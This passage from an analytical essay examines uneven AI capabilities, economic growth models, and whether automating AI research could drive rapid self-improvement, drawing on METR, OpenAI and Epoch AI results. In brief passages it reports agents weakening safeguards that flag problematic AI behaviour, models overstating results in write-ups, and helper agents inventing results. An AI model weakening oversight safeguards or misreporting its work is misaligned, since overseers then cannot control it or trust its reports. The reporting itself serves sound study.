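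Coey makes the same point about the economists' model, in which new ideas improve machines at all tasks through one general process. In reality, a bottleneck that limits the whole economy would be very profitable to remove, so companies would direct research at it. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers grow with investment. They would quickly relieve shortages of cognitive labor, but not a shortage of electricians. He grants that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

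If companies do work on bottlenecks, progress comes in jumps, which fits Amdahl's law. A system that handles 90% of a job may not seem to improve for a year, and then a single fix can make the job five times faster. A forecaster who relies on past gains would underestimate the next jump.

Mollick doesn't expect the jumps to add up to complete automation, because so far each one has exposed new tasks that need people. That fairly describes the record up to 2025, but it leaves out how much work each new gap contains. If a fix removes a gap that took 10% of the time and exposes another that takes 1%, the job still gets much faster. Some weaknesses, such as image encoding, are also easier to fix than others, such as the lack of permanent learning.

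### How fast the last tasks fall

Economists who accept all three premises still have to estimate how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. To measure past automation, Charles Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. That rate would halve the remaining tasks in about 40 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%, which would halve them in less than 17 years.

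Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and their results depend on it. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

They then simulate the future at both speeds. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In the updated version in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, that figure is 13%, a rate that would double the economy in less than six years. Unless people must always do some essential task, income in the fast simulation becomes infinite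 before 2060, a sign that the model has broken down.

If people keep doing 5% of tasks forever, automating the other 95% can raise output about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people's own productivity improves, which the simulations set at half a percent a year. But at the US economy's usual 2% annual growth in income per person, a 3.6-fold gain takes about 65 years. If it came within 10 or 15 years, most people would call it transformative, even with 5% of tasks never automated.

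Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model's structure but disputes the speed. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Weak links such as energy would then remain, but human labor would no longer be one of them, so people's slow improvement would stop holding back output. On this view, rapid growth doesn't require the tasks that might stay human, such as caring for a patient with dementia or playing professional sports.

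There is little evidence for the 2030 date. The blogger cites METR's time horizons, which measure mostly software tasks, and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work, where practice is slower and costs more. The economists' historical rate may err in the opposite direction, because their data end in 2023 at the latest and machines before then could not learn new tasks from general training. On this evidence, weak spots clearly slow the economic gains, but the length of the delay depends mostly on robots and on how quickly companies can remove successive bottlenecks.

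Weak spots also delay the benefits of AI more than the harms, because a production process needs every step to work, while disrupting it takes only one failure. In the working paper behind his talk, Charles Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attacker needs AI to be good at only one thing. If transformative AI includes changes for the worse, it could arrive well before AI can do most jobs.

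## The argument that only the skills of AI research matter

AI research may be another activity for which AI needs only a few skills. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (quoted in Hypernovelty's *The Runaway AI Train*). He was answering people who doubted that AI would soon master robotics. In his view, a model that can't fold a shirt could still do the work of an AI researcher, and huge numbers of such models could then work out how to build robots that fold shirts.

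The argument rests on four claims:

1. AI research is a limited bundle of skills.
2. AI companies train their models harder for these skills than for any others.
3. The failures on everyday tasks mostly involve skills outside the bundle.
4. Once AI can do AI research, it will repair its own remaining weaknesses.

If all four are true, a forecaster can ignore failures such as miscounting coffee mugs and watch only how well AI does AI research. If AI can do the research but can't repair its other weaknesses, AI companies might change very quickly while hospitals and building sites do not. If everyday failures come from defects that also harm research, automating the research will take longer.

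### The stages of AI research

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. The interviewees described their work as a loop of several stages and said which stages they thought AI could most easily take over.

| Stage | Typical work | Interviewees' view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Choosing a research direction, thinking of improvements | Harder to automate |
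| Code | Writing a first version, finding and fixing bugs | Easier |
| Experiments | Allocating computing power, submitting jobs | Unclear |
| Monitoring | Reading logs, rescuing training runs that fail | Easier |
| Analysis | Deciding what the results mean and what caused them | Harder |
| Choosing what to do next | Ranking ideas, planning the next experiment | Unclear |

The stages overlap. While coding a test of one idea, a researcher may hit a bug, guess its cause and run a small experiment to check the guess, which repeats the whole loop on a small scale. Coding and debugging take a lot of time. Choosing an idea is quick, but six of the eight called it extremely important, and one said that a dull topic determines the course of the rest of the project.

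Two interviewees expected that within five years AI agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain description. Two others expected little change, and one considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The first two were closer, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. All eight interviewees said that automation would reach coding and debugging before ideas and analysis, which is still the case at Anthropic. The company thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

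Whether AI research requires only a limited set of skills depends on how much of the work AI has to take over. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that full automation would require a broad set. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, handling images as well as text, and staying consistent over a large body of material. An AI that could replace a researcher entirely could therefore do most other jobs too. If so, forecasts for the full automation of AI research and for the automation of most jobs would give similar dates, and forecasters would gain nothing by ignoring AI's other weaknesses.

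AI companies also do much besides research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists raising money, hiring staff, buying hardware and managing offices. These tasks resemble the errands at which agents still often fail.

Anthropic replies that AI doesn't have to take over all of the work. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and this kind of work suits AI well. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work. If people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster under Amdahl's law.

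That figure is generous, because experiments take computing time however quickly AI writes the code, and a bad idea chosen in a few minutes can waste months. One of Owen's interviewees also doubted that researchers could hand over the coding without losing something, because writing the code themselves shows them every decision they will later have to question. Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe AI is progressing rapidly, but it concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce good judgment.

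### Why companies concentrate on it

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate one job, that of its own researchers. ("Takeoff" is the rise from today's AI to far more powerful systems.) AI companies can have only a few priorities, and he thinks they value other skills mainly as a way to raise or earn money.

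Paleka concludes from this that a teacher or novelist would see a more abrupt change than an AI researcher. Companies already look everywhere for gains in AI research and use each one as soon as it becomes possible, so AI takes over the research gradually. In other jobs, the possible gains accumulate unused until companies turn to those jobs, and then arrive together. He expected a period of a year or two in which publicly available models would perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

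If he is right, a model may be weak at an ordinary job only because nobody has tried very hard to fix the weakness. His account is a little too simple for 2026, when AI companies also buy simulated shops and spreadsheets for their models to practice on, though that spending fits his exception for skills that earn money.

Companies also have practical reasons to automate their own work first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives several. AI research happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large lead over its competitors, and no one has better data on how AI researchers work than the companies that employ them.

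Paleka lists tasks that companies could train for directly, including turning loose instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small faults, checking code for suspicious logic, spotting oddities in data, and raising an alarm when a training run goes wrong. A company can generate many examples of each task and score them automatically, or record what its staff type and train a model to imitate it.

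Judging ideas is different, because a researcher may not learn whether an idea was good until long after having it. Paleka still expects companies to train models on the whole sequence from idea to result. How practical this is depends on the size of the experiments. DeepSeek trained its model on about 5.3 million attempts at mathematics and programming problems. If each attempt had been a four-hour experiment on one chip, a company with 100,000 chips could have run them all in about nine days. The same company would have needed about 1,000 years if each experiment had taken 1,000 chips for a week.

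Models could therefore get plenty of practice at judging small experiments and almost none at judging the largest. Practice on small experiments may be enough if their results predict what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues consider that an open question, because researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small experiments, but not reliably.

So there is good evidence that companies concentrate on AI research, but this focus has helped much more with coding than with deciding what to code.

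### Everyday failures that also harm research

Some everyday failures probably matter little to AI research. The work mostly involves text, code and numbers, so an agent that misreads a chart can usually look up the figures behind it. But a model may also misjudge what is relevant, trust a false observation or fail to notice its own mistake, and these more general failures could spoil a research project as easily as an everyday task.

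In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each paper. The agents did all the engineering, but researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected them.

The research agents misjudged what was relevant, a weakness that SimpleBench's trick questions also test by burying one important everyday fact under irrelevant detail. The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments. The reviewers pointed out the most serious flaws, such as hand-picked test data, but listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them about the same weight.

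Kirgis and colleagues link both failures to a tendency of language models not to question the premise of a request, and cite SimpleBench as the clearest illustration. The link is plausible but untested. Leading models now match people on SimpleBench, so if both failures have the same cause, the newest models should also be better at deciding which criticism of a paper matters.

**Trusting a false observation.** In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Toner recounts that Claude sometimes told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. During the research, helper agents also invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every error. It also investigated a result that seemed to overturn its paper's conclusion and found a mistake in the statistics. Research of this kind leaves code and logs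 that an agent can check, while the shop's customers had no such record.

The agents did worse when an observation was true but did not prove as much as they thought. One agent looked for a signal inside a model that would reveal when the character of its input data had changed. After a handful of candidates failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. The grader Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Checking the logs would not have exposed the error, because every number in them could have been right.

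The Gemini agent that attributed its misplaced clicks to technical bugs had not detected its own mistake. The two research agents, however, had plenty of warning, because their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper in 15 rounds of revision. Both responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

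This counts somewhat against Ajeya Cotra's suggestion that unreliable agents mainly lack the ability to notice their mistakes and to learn from a few examples. These agents received critical reviews and still didn't change course. The reviewer saw only bad papers, so it might have rejected good ones too, but its complaints largely matched those of the human graders.

Some failures were more mundane. Both papers ran to a tenth page, over the conference's limit of nine, which a program that counts pages would fix. Models similarly break formatting rules on Humanity's First Exam.

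The evidence covers two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and the lead researchers openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Together, the test cases suggest that errors of judgment affect AI research, while errors of perception mostly do not. The argument could still hold if the leading companies don't need open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues accept that much of frontier AI development may consist of improving results on well-defined measures, which agents already do well.

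### How automated research could repair the rest

In her talk, Toner imagines one person saying that AI is bad at some things and another replying that this will last only until AI can automate AI research. She calls the reply "a canonical anti-jagged view", the standard reason for expecting unevenness to go away. She adds that this view might be right.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if running costs stay close to today's, one leading company could use its existing computers to do the work of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at AI research. Such companies now employ thousands. In this argument, the automated workforce would then improve the software it runs on, so the same computers could support a larger and better workforce.

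Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. In the usual definition, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest model of fully automated research, where the size of the workforce rises in step with software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency compares with the one before it as follows:

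time for this doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if it is lower, each takes longer than the last and progress slows. Estimates from past AI progress in three subfields put r between 1.2 and 1.9, so each doubling would take 11% to 28% less time than the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They consider the estimates uncertain. A shortage of computing power for experiments or training runs that take three months or more could prevent the acceleration.

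Speed alone doesn't fix a weakness, but some causes of unevenness are research problems that researchers could work on entirely inside a computer, such as improving image encoding or finding a method that lets models keep what they learn. Automated researchers could also produce training tasks in bulk. One employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he had used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments. At the pace reported for an engineer at the supplier Mechanize, one week per environment, one person would need about 19 years to build that many. The environments may not be of equal quality, but the comparison suggests that automation might speed up a slow, piecemeal process.

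The most powerful fix would be a model that learns new tasks from very few examples, an ability researchers call high sample efficiency. Such a model wouldn't need millions of attempts at accounting or nursing, so it would matter less that nobody had collected them. On this view, the remaining weaknesses share a cause and would disappear together soon after research removed it.

### What a data center cannot supply

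Several objections start from the fact that the estimates of r describe progress on the things AI researchers measure. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell whether they were making a model better at work they had never seen. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic grading of SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs. A test of running a restaurant would probably be more misleading, because programming is easier to check. Reed calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", in which AI would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at tests. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

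In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the same possibility by separating "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, so that AI might get much better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other valuable tasks. They also estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In a note about that work, METR (2026) lists abilities specific to research among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, along with shortages of data and computing power. Its researchers don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

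Missing data is a separate obstacle, because higher sample efficiency helps when examples are scarce but not when no usable record of the work exists. Reed suggests imagining how well AI would program if the internet had never existed. He thinks AI faces a similar lack of data for most other work today. He also cites analysts who attribute most recent efficiency gains to better data. If they are right, automated researchers would gain less from better algorithms than optimists hope.

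Physical trials limit the speed of research even when the data can be collected. In many fields, experts use the result of one experiment to design the next, which Toner and colleagues call serial experimentation. If developing a material takes 20 experiments in sequence and each takes a month, the work takes 20 months however many researchers are thinking about it. Better thinking could reduce the number of experiments, and robotic laboratories or accurate simulations could shorten each one. Such laboratories and simulations already exist in parts of robotics and materials science, but nobody knows how many other fields will be able to use them. Chan and colleagues likewise expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world than progress in AI research does.

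The problems these objections raise would slow the repairs but not prevent them, and Reed himself suggests some ways around them. AI companies could work in one industry at a time and learn from the results, or build factories and record the workers. A commenter on his essay replied that businesses that already run on software might supply plenty of data cheaply, and that a model's ability to generalize sometimes improves suddenly after long training.

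Automated research could therefore remove some causes of unevenness sooner than others. It could fix poor image encoding or models' forgetfulness within a few rounds of research, but would take longer to improve AI at work that depends on private records, customers' choices or physical trials. Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

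### What evidence could settle the disagreement

People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed these questions at the CSET workshop, held over a day and a half in July 2025. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people at everything. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas.

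Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Some imagined automation compounding until nothing held it back, and others imagined it compounding until the easy gains ran out. Others pictured the bottleneck of Amdahl's law. Still others pictured an "expanding pie", in which AI research speeds up but each advance creates new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central.

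New data may not settle the disagreement, because each group can explain away evidence that favors the other. Toner and colleagues cite models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Skeptics, who expected slow progress, could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists, who expected fast progress, could blame the software that connected the model to the screen. GPT-6 Astra has since done fairly well on a test of computer use, so optimists can say that models caught up as predicted, while skeptics can point to the office tasks it still fails.

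The report still recommends collecting evidence on whether skill at AI research spreads to other work. It suggests tracking three things as research becomes more automated: how many examples models need to learn a new task, how much practice in simulation helps with the real task, and how well automatic data collection works. A steady fall in the number of examples needed would support the claim that AI can repair its own weaknesses. If the number barely fell even as research became much more automated, Reed's position would look stronger.

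Toner and colleagues rank the skills of AI research in four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy and leading a program of work. The time AI takes to move from one level to the next gives some indication of when it will reach the top. The researchers knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for ideas or strategy. AI companies could fill part of this gap with internal records, for example by reporting how much computing power they give to AI-designed experiments. Otherwise outsiders may see little sign of progress at the highest levels until shortly before AI can do all of the research.

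## Where AI agents succeed and fail within AI research

Toner and colleagues suggested that AI companies could publish internal records of how far AI has taken over their research. OpenAI has published two sets since their workshop. In the first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

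The definition leaves some of the hardest work to people. Someone has to choose the question before a task is well defined, and "under human direction" allows that person to intervene. Over the previous six months, OpenAI's researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

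OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Every type grew between January and August 2026. Code was the largest type in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably afterward. High-level planning stayed a minimal share, but this is limited evidence that agents plan poorly, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines, so planning would account for few tokens even if agents did all of it.

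### What happens to tasks that researchers hand over

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) estimated how often agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person (estimated) | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
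|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase. The effect could be large, because success depends heavily on the kind of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A team that gave agents equal numbers of both would see a success rate of 52%. If it switched to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% with the same model.

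Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. In September OpenAI noted that researchers were giving models longer and higher-level tasks more often. Harder tasks lower the success rate, so the models may have improved by more than the doubling suggests. Comparing tasks of similar length partly corrects for this, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty.

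The September analysis was also limited because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A bug fix usually has a clear outcome, while a proposed research direction may not have one for months. The success rates are therefore probably a poor measure of how agents perform on the tasks that depend most on judgment. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

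The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI to take over both coding and monitoring early. They were right about monitoring, although agents' measured success there may be partly inflated, since an agent that reports no problems is correct whenever a run has none. The 25% for serving code is more surprising. Engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so difficulty checking the work can't fully explain the low figure. One possible reason is that the code has to fit a company's private software and hardware, and models' training data contains few examples of either.

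Agents' success rate fell less between the two time bands than it would have if they failed at a steady rate per hour of work. At a steady rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 0.46², or about 21%, of six-hour tasks. The actual figure for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. The same calculation for March predicts about 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to depend on the particular task, although researchers may also be choosier about the long tasks they delegate, which would produce the same pattern.

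Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks are still very useful to people who can quickly recognize a failure. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If a team's output were proportional to its size, six people with agents would produce at least as much as ten without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) nevertheless reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

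A success rate also doesn't measure what else an agent did while completing its task. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

### METR's longer tasks

OpenAI's figures depend on what its staff choose to delegate, whereas METR can give every model the same tasks. METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks to its earlier set, including some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended.

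The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

METR also tested research judgment, the ability to choose the questions, experiments and results worth pursuing when feedback is slow or unclear. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether the researchers found any of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that they found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

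A count of zero, if correct, is a poor result, but how poor depends on how many human proposals METR's staff would have found useful. Research groups discard most of their own ideas too. Philosophers often disagree about the quality of an argument, so the other task may partly measure agreement with particular graders. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, who helped lead the experiment with the two unpublished papers, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' shortcomings. He said researchers need to do much more work to understand them.

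The 27-hour figure is imprecise. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact difficulty. This ignores the people who failed, and METR has to estimate the time when nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed the data with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

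### Why horizons are shorter at the office

OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of their three-hour tasks, though a model that can do 27-hour tasks half the time should find a three-hour task easy. The writer Ramez Naam examines this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) by comparing benchmark-based horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He defines the horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He estimates that the benchmark horizon for early September is 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

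Those ratios look extreme partly because they use an 80% success standard. METR usually assumes that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time tasks double in length. If OpenAI's October rates of 46% and 35% apply to tasks of three and six hours, the odds fall by about 37% with each doubling. The 50% horizon is then about 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon about 17 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. At 50% success, the gap between METR's best result and OpenAI's real work is roughly elevenfold.

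An elevenfold difference is still large, and several things could contribute to it. Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks researchers assign can't be done as described, an agent needs to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The estimates of human time may also not be comparable. A researcher who knows a codebase well might fix a fault in two hours that would take a capable outsider two days, so a "two-hour task" at OpenAI could be much harder than one at METR. Naam answers objections about the index he used, impossible tasks, and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead.

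He also argues that benchmark makers tend to select tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Such marking can miss problems. Reed cites METR's March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject some code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, though according to METR's *Notes* the agents might be more useful with better prompting or human feedback. Tasks with clear answers also supply much of the evidence in METR's separate assessment of Anthropic. In that assessment, METR estimates that the company is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

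### Researchers with better models

A model that can't finish a task alone may still help a person finish it sooner, but METR has had trouble measuring how much. Its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take about 20% longer. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, in which developers again had to do some of their work without AI, and many refused to take part. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think this probably made the experiment underestimate AI's usefulness, since the people who refuse to give up AI are likely those who benefit most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

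METR's latest pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.) METR randomly gave each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

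The pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covers only one task, with a goal METR had already chosen. If choosing what to work on takes a fifth of a project and the newer model doesn't help with it, the speed-up for the whole project falls from 1.8 to about 1.55, by Amdahl's law. That is still a large gain from replacing one model with a later one.

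### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can come up with a new idea, rather than speed up a known script. The model must invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. In the first results, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments.

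Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" when asked whether it can automate research. A lab that relied on agents' own reports would overestimate its progress unless someone checked them, and people check research slowly.

This test was easier than open-ended research in one respect, because the agents had a clear target and could measure their progress by running experiments. They still didn't come close, so the lack of a score to aim at can't explain their failure here or the trouble with serving code.

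But the comparison is demanding, because Epoch AI chose a published method that worked, and researchers rarely publish the ideas they try and abandon. A human team with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper might also have reached only a small part of its gain. The test becomes less useful quickly, too. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so nobody can tell how much they invented.

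Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents more freedom than Epoch AI did. Their agents had to decide what would count as a convincing answer, while Epoch AI's had to find something that scored well. The agents in the Kirgis study were also better at engineering than at judgment.

METR has also had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. It uses a measure called an expenditure horizon, which compares agents with people by money spent instead of task length. In July 2026, after preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000, METR (2026) put the agents' horizon between zero and $3,000. Many people have already contributed ideas to public contests like this one, so the easy improvements may be gone before an agent starts.

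The models have improved since these experiments, but a high score on a general index still doesn't guarantee good research work. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included the two leaders of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

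### Predicting which advances will happen

A researcher with good judgment has some sense of which ideas will work before testing them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in AI models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific results published from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines and turned them into forecasting questions. They asked six models these questions and judged each mainly on results that appeared after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 was best at choosing the right approach.

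| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.4's result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four technical approaches would succeed | 79.2% correct | 25% |
| Whether an advance would happen by a given date | 49.1% correct | 50% |
| A workable method, in its own words | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| The month in which the result would appear | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

GPT-5.4 could usually pick the right approach from a list, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. None of the six models exceeded 52.6% accuracy on that question, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Graders found the models' own proposals moderately feasible, but the proposals only weakly resembled the methods scientists later used. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for resemblance, 3.3 out of 10.

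The near-chance result is weaker evidence about forecasting than it appears, because GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time on questions about results published before its training data ended, some of which it might have read about. If models do equally badly on questions about past results, the questions may measure something other than the ability to forecast.

A 2025 study found that certain compounds strengthened the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that the claim was new and very specific. It answered yes to an altered version in which the compounds did *not* strengthen the painkillers. Both answers were wrong, but the first was reasonable because most precise predictions about unpublished experiments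 fail. Few scientists would do well on such questions without inside knowledge.

Part of the lateness also comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the events. They included only results that had appeared by March 2026 and left out advances that hadn't happened yet, so a forecaster who allowed for long delays would look too late. Llama 3.3, one of the weaker models at choosing approaches, predicted dates most accurately, with an average error of 4.9 months. A better understanding of science doesn't seem to have made the models better at predicting dates.

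Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models simply lacked information. Using a random sample of 500 results, they let the models search the web for material published before the cutoff. The models performed better with this search but still worse than with unrestricted search, and they could not reliably predict later findings.

### Is research judgment a separate ability?

These studies allow two interpretations. Judgment may be the same general ability that lets models write code, and look worse only because research takes longer and gives less feedback. Or it may be a separate ability that improves more slowly. If the first is right, forecasters can treat longer time horizons as early evidence of better judgment, but if the second is right, a model could reach a time horizon of months and still choose bad projects.

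The length of a research task is usually correlated with how easy it is to check, so comparing tasks that differ in only one of these helps separate the explanations.

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions on Google's Humanity's First Exam correctly | Best models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks |
| **Hard to check** | Models score philosophical arguments worse than people do | Graders reject the agents' research papers |

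Models do well on both short and long tasks when the answers are easy to check, and worse than people on both when they are not. This is evidence against task length as the main cause of failure. Scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes, so a model has little time to go off track. OpenAI's figures also support this, because the drop in success from shorter to longer tasks was smaller than the difference between monitoring and serving code.

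The evidence is messier than the table suggests. The cells come from different models and tests, and the philosophical arguments come from a single task that may have little to do with AI research. Serving code and Epoch AI's invention task don't fit the pattern, because agents did badly on them even though the results can be measured.

The invention task suggests that agents might lack good judgment about which ideas to test. When an agent can test its ideas, good judgment mainly reduces the number of tests it needs. If one idea in 100 works and each test costs $1,000, an agent that picks at random will spend about $100,000 on average to find one that works. An agent whose picks work one time in ten will spend about $10,000. Cheap experiments can therefore make up for poor judgment, which may be why agents do well at optimizing small programs. Poor judgment is much harder to make up for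 when a single test uses thousands of chips for weeks.

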